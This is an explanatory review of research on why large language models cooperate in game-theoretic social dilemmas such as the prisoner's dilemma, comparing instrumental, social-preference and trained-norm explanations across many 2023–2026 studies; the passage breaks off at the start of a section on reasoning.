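# Why Language Models Cooperate in Social Dilemmas: Material Payoffs, Social Preferences or Trained Norms

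## The games, the models and the three explanations

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In recent years researchers have tested the models in games that economists and psychologists use to study cooperation among people. Many of these games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. Models often cooperate in these games, sometimes even when not cooperating would have earned them more points. A model may cooperate because it is pursuing its own points over a longer horizon, because it gives weight to what the other players receive, or because it follows a rule of conduct that it acquired in training.

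### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher formulated the best-known social dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker later formalised it, as Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) recount in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two players choose at the same moment, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or to defect. To cooperate is to take the action that costs oneself and helps the other player. To defect is to take the action that pays oneself more at the other's expense. The rules then assign each player a payoff in points or money, with player A's number first in each cell:

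| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) used these usual values to test five models in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*.

Suppose the game lasts a single round. If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's dominant choice because it gives A more points whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

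This result holds for any four payoffs ranked in the same order, from highest to lowest: lone defector, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, lone cooperator. Researchers often also require that two cooperators earn more together than a defector and a cooperator do. Here the totals are 6 for two cooperators and 5 for a mixed pair, so the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

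Defection is dominant in terms of points, but a player who cares about something besides their own points can have a good reason to cooperate. Economists therefore distinguish the payoff from utility, a number that ranks outcomes by how strongly an agent's choices favour them. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) state in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* that the entries in their tables are material payoffs and that they make no claim about how these relate to utility.

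In one-shot play, the players make one decision and never meet again. In repeated play, they face the same partner for several rounds and can respond to what happened earlier. A player who defects against a partner who would otherwise keep cooperating gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3). If the partner then defects for good, the player gets 2 points fewer in every later round (1 instead of 3). One later round cancels the gain, and any more leave the player worse off than if they had kept cooperating. Some experimenters announce the number of rounds, while others give only the probability that the game stops after each round, so players never know in advance which round is the last.

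### Four other games

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player keeps an endowment or puts it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. With four players and a pool that doubles, each point contributed earns the group 2 points but returns half a point to the contributor.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Keeping everything maximises the dictator's payoff, but people seldom do so, as Phelps and Russell (2024) note in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*.

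In the ultimatum game, the recipient can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. A generous offer may therefore reflect concern for the recipient or merely fear of rejection, and a recipient who rejects a small offer gives up money.

In the trust game, an investor sends part of a budget to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies the amount (often by three), and the trustee decides how much to send back. The investor can profit from sending money, but in a single round the trustee only loses money by returning any of it.

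### How researchers run a game on a model

To test a language model, researchers write a prompt that sets out the rules, the payoffs and usually the history of play, and they read the model's move from its reply. In their main prompt, for example, Pal and colleagues describe an interaction with another agent over several rounds, give both sides the options L and R, list the points for all four combinations, and define the final reward as the total over all rounds. They then report the previous round and ask for a single letter with no explanation. L stands for cooperation, but the prompt doesn't contain that word.

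Labels of this kind are meant to keep the model from recognising a famous game and answering accordingly. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, used the colours blue and yellow for that reason. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, drew the labels at random from six pairs of letters and shuffled their order, so that any bias towards one letter or the first option would average out. Neutral labels probably do not hide the game completely, because a model trained on the research literature may well recognise the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1.

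Prompts differ more in the goal they state. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) told their models to get as many points as possible in the long run. Gao and Raffo also asked for the highest total, but added that the model was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. The main prompt of Pal and colleagues defines the reward without telling the model to maximise it. When they added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", three of their five models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) switched to defecting almost always. A model that cooperates when told to maximise points is departing from its instructions, whereas a model given no such goal has to supply its own.

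A language model can give different answers to the same question because it picks each fragment of text at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next fragments. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Because one answer reveals little, researchers ask the same question many times and report the share of cooperative answers. Pal and colleagues asked each model 50 times for its opening move and 50 times for its move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

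A model's cooperation rate usually describes one system answering repeatedly, while a human rate averages over people who behave differently. Gächter and colleagues observed students in eight one-shot games and found that 25% always defected, 8% always cooperated and the rest cooperated in some games and defected in others.

The partner can be another copy of the same model (self-play), a different model, or a script. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of each model play one another for 200 rounds. Self-play shows what a group of identical agents would do. Its drawback, as the researchers point out, is that replacing the model also replaces its partners, and with them the whole history it responds to.

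A scripted partner follows a fixed strategy. One common script is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Another is grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. Fontana and colleagues used partners that cooperated at random with a set probability, in 100-round games that they repeated 100 times.

They also checked whether the models understood the game, which many earlier researchers had taken for granted. For instance, they asked for the lowest payoff available in a round or a player's move in round 5. The models answered most types of question correctly at least 80% of the time. Without such a check, apparent generosity could be a misreading of the payoffs.

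### Where a model's behaviour comes from

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large collection of text, which includes game theory and a lot of everyday talk about fairness, promises and revenge. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it on demonstrations, which pair requests with the kind of answer they want. They then train it on preferences or rewards. Human raters or an automatic scorer judge the model's answers, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers.

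Liu and colleagues call the versions of a model saved after these stages Base, SFT and Aligned, and they compare all three within seven families of openly released models. "Aligned" refers only to the stage of training and doesn't mean that the model behaves well. Most people only use models that have completed every stage, so a chatbot's tendency to cooperate could have originated at any of them.

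### From "nicer than humans" to no common pattern

*Playing games with GPT* (Brookins and DeBacker, 2024) reports simulations run in June 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The model cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with about 37% for people in laboratory experiments. It also divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game.

Fontana and colleagues then found that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 were both more cooperative than human players and notably forgiving, at least while the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds. But there were exceptions even in early studies. In the same experiments, Llama 3 exploited every partner except one that always cooperated. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 responded to a single defection by defecting in every later round.

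The human figure also needs some care. Affonso gives the same average of about 37% for one-shot games and takes it from Mengel (2018), whose *Risk and Temptation* pools 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. But the average covers a wide range. When Charness and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from $3 to $6 and kept the other three payoffs fixed, cooperation rose from 23% to 60%. Gächter and colleagues found rates from 28% to 64% across eight games and two pools of participants. Whether a model is "more cooperative than people" therefore depends on the payoffs, the people and whether partners stay the same. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, participants cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed.

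Affonso measured cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5% among 25 models in repeated games, so "nicer than humans" no longer describes language models as a group. It still fits some of the smaller and older ones. Gao and Raffo tested five open models in runs of 100 rounds, and Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round, whether its partner stayed the same or changed. Their study is small, and another of the five models, Microsoft's Phi, cooperated only 28% of the time with a fixed partner.

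### Three explanations for one act

A cooperation rate records what a model did, and the open question concerns its motive. "Motive" here means whatever in the model systematically produces the choice, and the word carries no assumption about consciousness. The three candidates are these:

- Instrumental cooperation: the model cooperates because doing so raises its own total payoff, for instance by keeping a partner cooperative in later rounds.
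- Social preference: the model cooperates because its utility depends on the other players' payoffs as well as its own, and the outcomes it expects from cooperating rank higher on that scale.
- Norm: the model cooperates because it follows a rule about which action is appropriate, at some cost in payoff, and no taste for certain distributions of payoffs accounts for the rule.

A trained norm is one the model follows because of its training text, demonstrations, feedback or written principles. A model can have more than one of the three motives, or different ones in different situations.

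Suppose a model plays ten rounds against tit-for-tat and cooperates throughout, earning 30 points. Had it always defected, it would have earned 14, with 5 from the first round and 1 from each of the other nine, so self-interest can account for most of what it did. A social preference also accounts for it. In a single round, cooperating with a cooperator loses the model 2 points and gains its partner 3, while cooperating with a defector loses it 1 and gains its partner 4. A model that puts enough weight on its partner's points would accept either trade without considering later rounds. A model that follows the rule "cooperate with anyone who has not wronged you" would also make the same ten moves, without weighing any points.

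Varying the payoffs does not automatically distinguish between the explanations. Charness and colleagues list several theories that predict the rise in human cooperation they found. One is simple altruism, and another is reciprocity, the readiness to repay kindness even when doing so lowers one's own payoff. A third is that people bring to a one-shot game the norms they learned in repeated dealings, where a higher reward for mutual cooperation makes cooperation easier to sustain.

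One-shot games remove the instrumental motive to cooperate, at least for a player who believes there will be no later round. Social preferences and norms could still explain cooperation, and a norm may well be a habit that once served self-interest.

It matters which explanation is right because they predict different behavior when the setting changes. Companies already use language models to negotiate contracts and buy supplies. Suppose a company takes a model that cooperated reliably in ten-round tests and has it negotiate with a supplier it will never meet again. If the cooperation was instrumental, the model will probably take as much as it can, because there are no later rounds in which cooperating could benefit it. If the cooperation came from a social preference, the model should keep cooperating until the cost is too high relative to the supplier's gain. If it came from a norm, the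 size of the gain may hardly matter, and the model's behavior will depend largely on whether it applies the norm to purchasing negotiations.

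## Cooperation as a means to a higher payoff

A model that cooperates to earn more points should stop once cooperating no longer earns it more. Researchers can use game theory to work out when that happens, so this explanation is easier to test than the other two. Testing it still requires deciding what it means for a model to earn anything.

### What a payoff is to a model

People in laboratory games take their winnings home, but a language model never spends its points, and it is unclear why 30 points would be better for it than 14. The points can still influence its choices in several ways.

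In the simplest case, the prompt states the model's goal. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tells every model that its objective is to maximise its total points. This follows the usual assumption in game theory that a player's payoffs capture everything the player cares about. *CoopEval* notes that the games would not be real dilemmas otherwise. For example, a player who valued the other's points as highly as its own would cooperate.

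The payoff can also belong to someone else. A model that buys supplies for a company, which economists call the model's principal, spends the company's money. Affonso has this kind of use in mind. A generous model gives away the principal's money, and the principal may well prefer a model that drives a harder bargain.

The model may instead be playing a role, such as the human decision-maker in Gao and Raffo's prompt. The payoff then belongs to the character, and the model's choices may reflect what it has learned about how such people behave.

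Many prompts don't specify which of these applies. Pal and colleagues' main prompt defines a reward and comes with the general instruction "Follow specified goals". A model could reasonably treat the reward as its goal, but the prompt doesn't explicitly require this.

If a model cooperates only as a means to a higher payoff, it should cooperate when its partner can reward it later and stop when the partner can't. Researchers can test this without settling what the model wants.

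### When cooperation pays

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner who plays grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. After each round, another follows with probability *d*.

A player who always cooperates gets 3 points in every round that takes place. The expected total is:

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*)

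A player who defects gets 5 points now. The partner then defects for good, so the best the player can do is to defect as well and get 1 point in every later round:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*)

Cooperating is at least as good if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore:

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

So a selfish player should cooperate with this partner if the chance of another round is at least one half. If the chance is lower, even a partner who never forgives cannot make steady cooperation worthwhile.

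More forgiving partners are easier to exploit. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect, cooperate during one round of punishment, and then repeat the cycle. Each cycle earns 5 and then 0, whereas cooperating in both rounds is worth 3 + 3*d*. Constant cooperation therefore earns at least as much only if *d* is at least two thirds.

Self-interested players can sustain cooperation only above the threshold, and even there it isn't guaranteed. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, however long the game is likely to last.

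Pal and colleagues told models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded roughly as a selfish player would. It opened with cooperation in 49 of 50 trials when the stopping probability was 1%, but in only 10 of 50 when it was 50%. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 always opened with cooperation, and GPT-5 did so in 49 of 50 trials even at 50%. After exploiting its partner, however, GPT-5 cooperated in 43 of 50 trials when the stopping probability was 1% and in only 9 of 50 when it was 50%.

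At 50%, cooperation only breaks even against a partner who never forgives, and it loses points against tit-for-tat. It is therefore hard to explain opening with cooperation by self-interest, unless the model expects an exceptionally harsh partner. But 50% is the highest value in this experiment, so this result doesn't show what the models do when steady cooperation cannot raise their payoff at all.

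Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour is especially hard to explain as a calculation of points. At every stopping probability, it cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it. A partner who always defects against this rule gets 5, then 1, then 5 again, which averages 3, the same as steady cooperation. Because the 5 comes first, any chance that the game will end gives the defector a higher expected score than steady cooperation would. Claude's rule therefore leaves it open to exploitation, and Claude did not adjust the rule as the end became more likely.

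GPT-4, an older model, made the opposite mistake. According to Pal and colleagues, in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, however small. When the game is likely to be long, a player who always defects loses most of the points it could have earned with a cooperative partner.

### Backward induction and the last round

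The calculation changes when both players know which round is the last. Suppose a game has exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows round 10, so defecting there gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. If both players will defect in round 10 anyway, cooperating in round 9 cannot secure later cooperation, so they should defect then too. The same reasoning applies to round 8, and so on back to the first round. This argument, called backward induction, implies that two perfectly selfish and rational players never cooperate.

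The first step of this argument is much more reliable than the others. A player who knows that the current round is the last can see that defection gives a higher payoff whatever the partner does. To defect in round 9, the player has to expect the partner to defect in round 10 whatever happens in round 9, and each earlier step adds another such expectation.

If the partner might reward cooperation, a selfish player may do better by cooperating for most of a repeated game and defecting near the end. David Kreps and colleagues worked out this reputation-building strategy in 1982. Cooperation in the early rounds can therefore be self-interested even when the players know when the game will end.

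The last round is more informative than earlier rounds because cooperating can no longer raise a player's later payoff. A model that values its partner's points, or follows a rule such as "treat others as they have treated you", has the same reason to cooperate in round 10 as in round 1. The comparison works best with a partner who has cooperated so far, because social preferences and norms can also lead a player to punish a defector. People fall between purely self-interested players and those who keep cooperating. According to Affonso, they typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games.

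Pal and colleagues ran nearly this test. They paired each of five models with itself and with the other four, and showed both players the full history. In one version, they told the models that the game "lasts at least 10 rounds", and every model cooperated in every round. In the other, the game lasted exactly ten rounds. GPT-5 cooperated until the last round of each game and then defected, while the other four models cooperated to the end.

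Every partner had cooperated up to that point, so the models had no defection to retaliate against. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 each gave up 2 points they could have taken without risk. But the models had to answer with a single letter and no explanation, and some may have repeated the established pattern without considering the end of the game.

### Three patterns among 25 models

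Affonso looked for the same effect on a larger scale, with 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs and three public goods games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the current round number and the total number of rounds. Sixteen models, mostly smaller and cheaper, played each other, themselves and scripted partners. The nine larger models played only the scripted partners, and faced each one only once per game.

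GPT-5 Nano cooperated least overall (1.5%) and Claude Opus 4.6 most (71.5%). The models were much more alike in games of coordination and competition, so differences in general skill at games probably don't explain the gap.

Cooperation also changed between model generations, in opposite directions at two developers. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% in version 2.0 to 28.5% in version 2.5 and 56.8% in version 3. But neither trend holds for all of the company's models. OpenAI's larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7%, down from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the difference between small and large models may come from their partners, since only the small ones played against other language models.

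The behaviour near the end of the game says more about motives than these averages. The following table shows how often five of the models cooperated in three of the rounds, and how they responded to their partner's previous move over the whole game:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
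| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of last rounds, practically the same rate as in round 9, so the announced end had no visible effect on this model. The figure includes games against scripts that defect often or always, which lower it because Claude almost never cooperated after a defection.

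Affonso suggests that the larger Claude models treat cooperation as a goal in itself, noting that they still mention fairness and mutual benefit in the last round. But a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its choice. Affonso also acknowledges that these models may not apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

That caveat matters less for the last round than for the earlier ones. Defecting in round 10 only requires noticing that the game is ending, which the prompt makes clear. The models also did reasonably well in games that require several steps of strategic thought. They could probably see that defection would give them a higher payoff, but the experiment cannot show whether they considered it. Claude models also differed from one another. Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate nearly halved in the last round, while the newer Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 58.9%.

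The pooled rates also include one game, out of ten, in which two players share a resource and both get nothing if they take too much between them. Even a selfish player may hold back in the last round of that game, so last-round figures for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma alone would be clearer evidence.

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54.1% to 0% in the last round, and GPT-4.1's fell from 47.1% to 1.5%. A self-interested player would behave this way if it expected its partner to return cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 32 points, 2 more than cooperating in all ten. The result fits the instrumental explanation well, although a model that had learned from textbooks to defect in the last round would do the same.

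GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, this earns the model less than half the points it could have had. Constant defection makes sense only against partners who will defect anyway or who cooperate no matter what. A low cooperation rate therefore doesn't show that a model is good at pursuing its own payoff.

### Defection as a mistake about the future

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can lose points even when it is trying to earn them. The study tested five small open models, three of them reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In games of 30 rounds, the reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of only a single round.

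Qwen3-8B wrote out a calculation in which the partner cooperates with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average, and defecting earns 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Defecting always earns more, so the model chose to defect. The calculation is correct for one round, but it treats *p* as fixed even though the partner's later cooperation depends on what the model does now.

Without changing the payoffs or rules, the researchers then added a reminder that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total over the whole game. They measured the effect by comparing how often a model cooperated with generous scripts and with scripts designed to extort it. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two rates rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. It cooperated more steadily with the generous scripts and still stopped cooperating with the extortionate ones.

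Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, showed no such improvement. Its cooperation did not follow its partner's generosity with or without the reminder, so it is unlikely to be cooperating to raise its own long-term payoff.

The reminder may have partly hinted that cooperation was the right answer. Even so, Qwen's selective response suggests that much of its earlier defection came from looking only one round ahead. Such a model could appear selfish in one experiment and cooperative in the next while pursuing the same goal.

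### One-shot games, and four ways to change them

Tewolde and colleagues first tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning on games played only once. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players choose at the same time, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each pick a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to pick a number just below the other's, and this reasoning leads both to pick 2.

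All the newer models consistently defected in these one-shot games, usually in every trial. Reasoning made no difference, as Gemini without reasoning and Qwen also defected. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its points in about 80% of cases.

GPT-4o may have cooperated for reasons other than kindness. Each model could answer with probabilities, such as a 70% chance of one action and 30% of the other. In some answers, GPT-4o correctly identified the action that always yields a higher payoff, then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

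The researchers then added four arrangements that can make cooperation pay without forcing anyone to cooperate:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and they see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players get a new partner in every round, but they can see how that partner has recently behaved. In an extended version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
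- **Mediation:** Players can hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates if everyone delegates and defects if only some do.
- **Contracts:** Players can sign an agreement that attaches payments to actions. It takes effect only if everyone signs.

In this prisoner's dilemma, the four payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for cooperating with an unforgiving partner is (3 − 2) / (3 − 1), which is again 0.5. An 80% chance of another round is well above that threshold.

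Mediation works even when the game is played only once. If the other player delegates, a player who also delegates gets 2 points, while one who refuses gets at most 1, because the mediator then defects on the other player's behalf. If the other player does not delegate, the mediator defects for the player who does, which is the best reply anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse than acting alone.

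Contracts change the payoffs. If a contract gives anyone who cooperates 2 points from the other player, cooperating earns 2 points whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 1, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 points but has to give up 2. Selfish players should therefore sign the contract and cooperate.

Each model designed a mediator or contract, and all the models voted on which to use. The table gives the results on a scale from 0, the payoff when everybody defects, to 1, the payoff when everybody cooperates. Scores are averaged over the four games, so they do not translate directly into cooperation rates. The last column simulates a population in which models that earn more become more common.

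| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection for high earners |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, extended record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These results are strong evidence that current models can cooperate as a means to a higher payoff. The same models that defected in the plain game cooperated when a contract or a mediator made cooperation more rewarding, even though there were no later rounds. Selecting for models with high payoffs lowered payoffs further in the plain game but raised them close to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts, where cooperative models did well because cooperating increased their payoffs.

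Repetition helped more in some games than in others. On the same scale, it brought payoffs to about 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.89 in the trust game, but only to about 0.33 in the public goods game. With three players, it is harder to punish one defector without also hurting the third player.

Changing the chance of another round from 70% to 80% or 90% made little difference to repeated play. All three values are above the threshold of one half, so a selfish player facing an unforgiving partner would also behave the same way at each. The result therefore doesn't show that the models are indifferent to the future.

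The reputation results fit a payoff explanation less well. Tewolde and colleagues prove that reputation can sustain full cooperation among selfish players if another round is likely enough. In practice, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The basic version of reputation also worked better when further rounds were less likely, even though selfish players then have less reason to cooperate. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under reputation, so low cooperation alone would not be irrational, but these two patterns are harder to explain as self-interest.

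Jung and colleagues isolated one part of the reputation motive by telling models in single-round games either that future partners would see their choice or that it would remain anonymous. The reasoning models cooperated about 12 percentage points more often when the choice was public, and the other models about 4 points more often. Concern for reputation therefore had a modest effect on the reasoning models.

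Tewolde and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the models' written reasoning into 15 kinds of justification. The most common were maximising one's own payoff and looking for an equilibrium. In games with repetition or reputation, the models often mentioned influencing other players or judging whether to trust them. They almost never cited inequality or social norms. This fits instrumental cooperation, but the researchers had prompted the models to maximise their points, so a model that cites its own payoff may only be restating its instructions.

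### Why the studies seem to disagree

At first sight, it is puzzling that Affonso found cooperation rates around 70% among the larger Claude models when Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude defects. The two studies even share a model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they asked it to play different games for different goals:

| Experiment | Goal in the prompt | Number of rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
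| Affonso | None in the published example | 10, announced | Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperates 69% of the time overall and 32% in the last round |
| Pal and colleagues, known end | "Final reward" defined as total points | 10, announced | Only GPT-5 defects in the last round |
| Tewolde and colleagues, one-shot | Maximise total points | 1 | All models except GPT-4o defect |
| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition | Maximise total points | 80% chance of another round | In the prisoner's dilemma, payoffs reach 0.77 on the scale from 0 to 1 |

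The two studies disagree much less if we compare only their repeated games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, mutual cooperation earns each player 2 points per round and mutual defection earns 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.81 points per round and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77. Both models evidently cooperated a great deal in these games, as they did in Affonso's study.

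The number of rounds cannot be the whole explanation, because no rounds follow the last one, just as none follow a one-shot game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in about a third of last rounds. Shared history may account for some of this, since a player in round 10 may be reciprocating nine rounds of cooperation, which a player in a one-shot game cannot do. The instruction to maximise points is the other obvious possible explanation.

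Pal and colleagues provide the best evidence on the instruction, because the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was the only change they made to the prompt. It made three of their models defect almost always. Claude Sonnet 4 went from opening with cooperation in all 50 trials to never doing so. An effect this large could easily account for the remaining gap between the other two studies, although Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the model both of those studies tested.

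However, the instruction did not simply make these three models better at earning points. The prompt described a game of several rounds with no announced end, in which constant defection does badly against any partner who returns cooperation. Claude, for example, defected even after a round of mutual cooperation. It may have taken the instruction as a request to be selfish and picked the move that looks selfish, without working out what would earn the most.

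GPT-5 behaved much more like a player who works out when cooperation earns more points. When told to maximise its own points, it opened with cooperation in all 50 trials, always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never cooperated after its partner had exploited it. In the ten-round games, where the prompt did not tell it to maximise anything, it cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, which earned it 2 extra points.

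## Whether choices follow payoff size, reasoning and similarity to the partner

A model that works out which move will earn it the most should play the same way if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number. More time to think should bring it closer to the move with the highest payoff. Decision theorists disagree about whether learning that its partner reasons much as it does should affect its choice.

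### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

If a researcher multiplies the usual payoffs by 100, to 500, 300, 100 and 0, defection still earns more in a single round. In repeated play, the threshold for cooperating with an unforgiving partner is still (500 − 300) / (500 − 100) = 0.5. A pure payoff maximiser would therefore make the same choices at every scale, and so would a player who adds a fixed share of the partner's points to its own. Researchers can use this test to detect a failure to calculate, but not to distinguish selfish players from generous ones.

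Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this on five commercial models. Each model played ten rounds against a copy of itself and was told the number of rounds in advance. The researchers described the game as a criminal interrogation and told the players to keep their penalties low. If both players cooperated, each got 2 penalty points, and if both defected, each got 6. A lone defector got 0 and its partner got 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They wrote the prompt in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and gave each player a persona, either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The five models made 200,000 decisions in 10,000 games.

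Every model's cooperation rate changed with the payoff scale by more than chance can explain. The table gives each model's lowest and highest rates, with the multiplier in brackets. The persona effect is the cooperation rate of the "cooperative" players minus that of the "selfish" ones, in percentage points.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Persona effect, all penalties at most 1 | Persona effect, larger penalties |
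|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% (0.25) | 45.2% (1) | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% (0.01) | 68.0% (5) | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% (1,000) | 87.2% (0.25) | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% (100) | 49.4% (0.1) | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% (0.01) | 91.0% (2) | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were ordinary whole numbers. GPT also cooperated more at larger scales, while Qwen cooperated slightly less. Because these changes partly offset each other, the models' average cooperation rate varied by only 15 percentage points across the ten scales, compared with 64 points for Grok alone.

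Grok's cooperation rate was 88% at a payoff multiplier of 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. If the model were simply making fewer mistakes as the stakes rose, the rate should normally move in one direction, so this looks more like a reaction to the particular numbers it was given. Its rate of cooperating on the opening move, before either player had done anything, also varied by 76 percentage points across the scales.

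The effect of scale also varied by language. In French, Claude's cooperation rate fell from 65% at the smallest scale to 37% at the original one, but in Chinese it rose from 53% to 69%. Differences between languages may come from the prompts, because the five versions were not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions listed penalties but then told the model to maximise its reward. This mismatch cannot explain the effect of scale within a language, because the wording stayed the same across scales.

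When no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when given a "selfish" persona than when given a "cooperative" one. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona, Qwen and Grok still cooperated more under the selfish one, and the persona made little difference to GPT. Han and colleagues think the story may have confused Qwen and Grok, since a suspect can cooperate with either a partner in crime or the interrogator. But the story was the same at every scale, so this ambiguity alone does not explain why Claude and Gemini changed direction. A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed its persona at every scale. The researchers reported its results separately because Google had labelled it a preview version.

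These findings count heavily against the idea that the five models were calculating payoffs in this experiment. They are weaker evidence of what the models can do, because the models produced only about two tokens (fragments of text) per decision, too few to work anything out in writing. The version of Grok was also explicitly a non-reasoning one. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, let five models reason before answering a one-shot dilemma, and multiplying the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Reasoning may well explain why the two experiments' results differ, but the multipliers differed too. The largest shifts in the experiment without reasoning came with decimal payoffs such as 0.02 and 0.06, and neither study gave decimals to models that reason first.

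### Giving the model time to think

Reasoning should help a selfish model find the move with the highest payoff for itself. In a one-shot dilemma that move is defection, so the model should defect more reliably the longer it thinks. In a repeated game, more thought could lead it to either cooperate or defect. A selfish model should also keep everything in the dictator game and never pay to punish a stranger.

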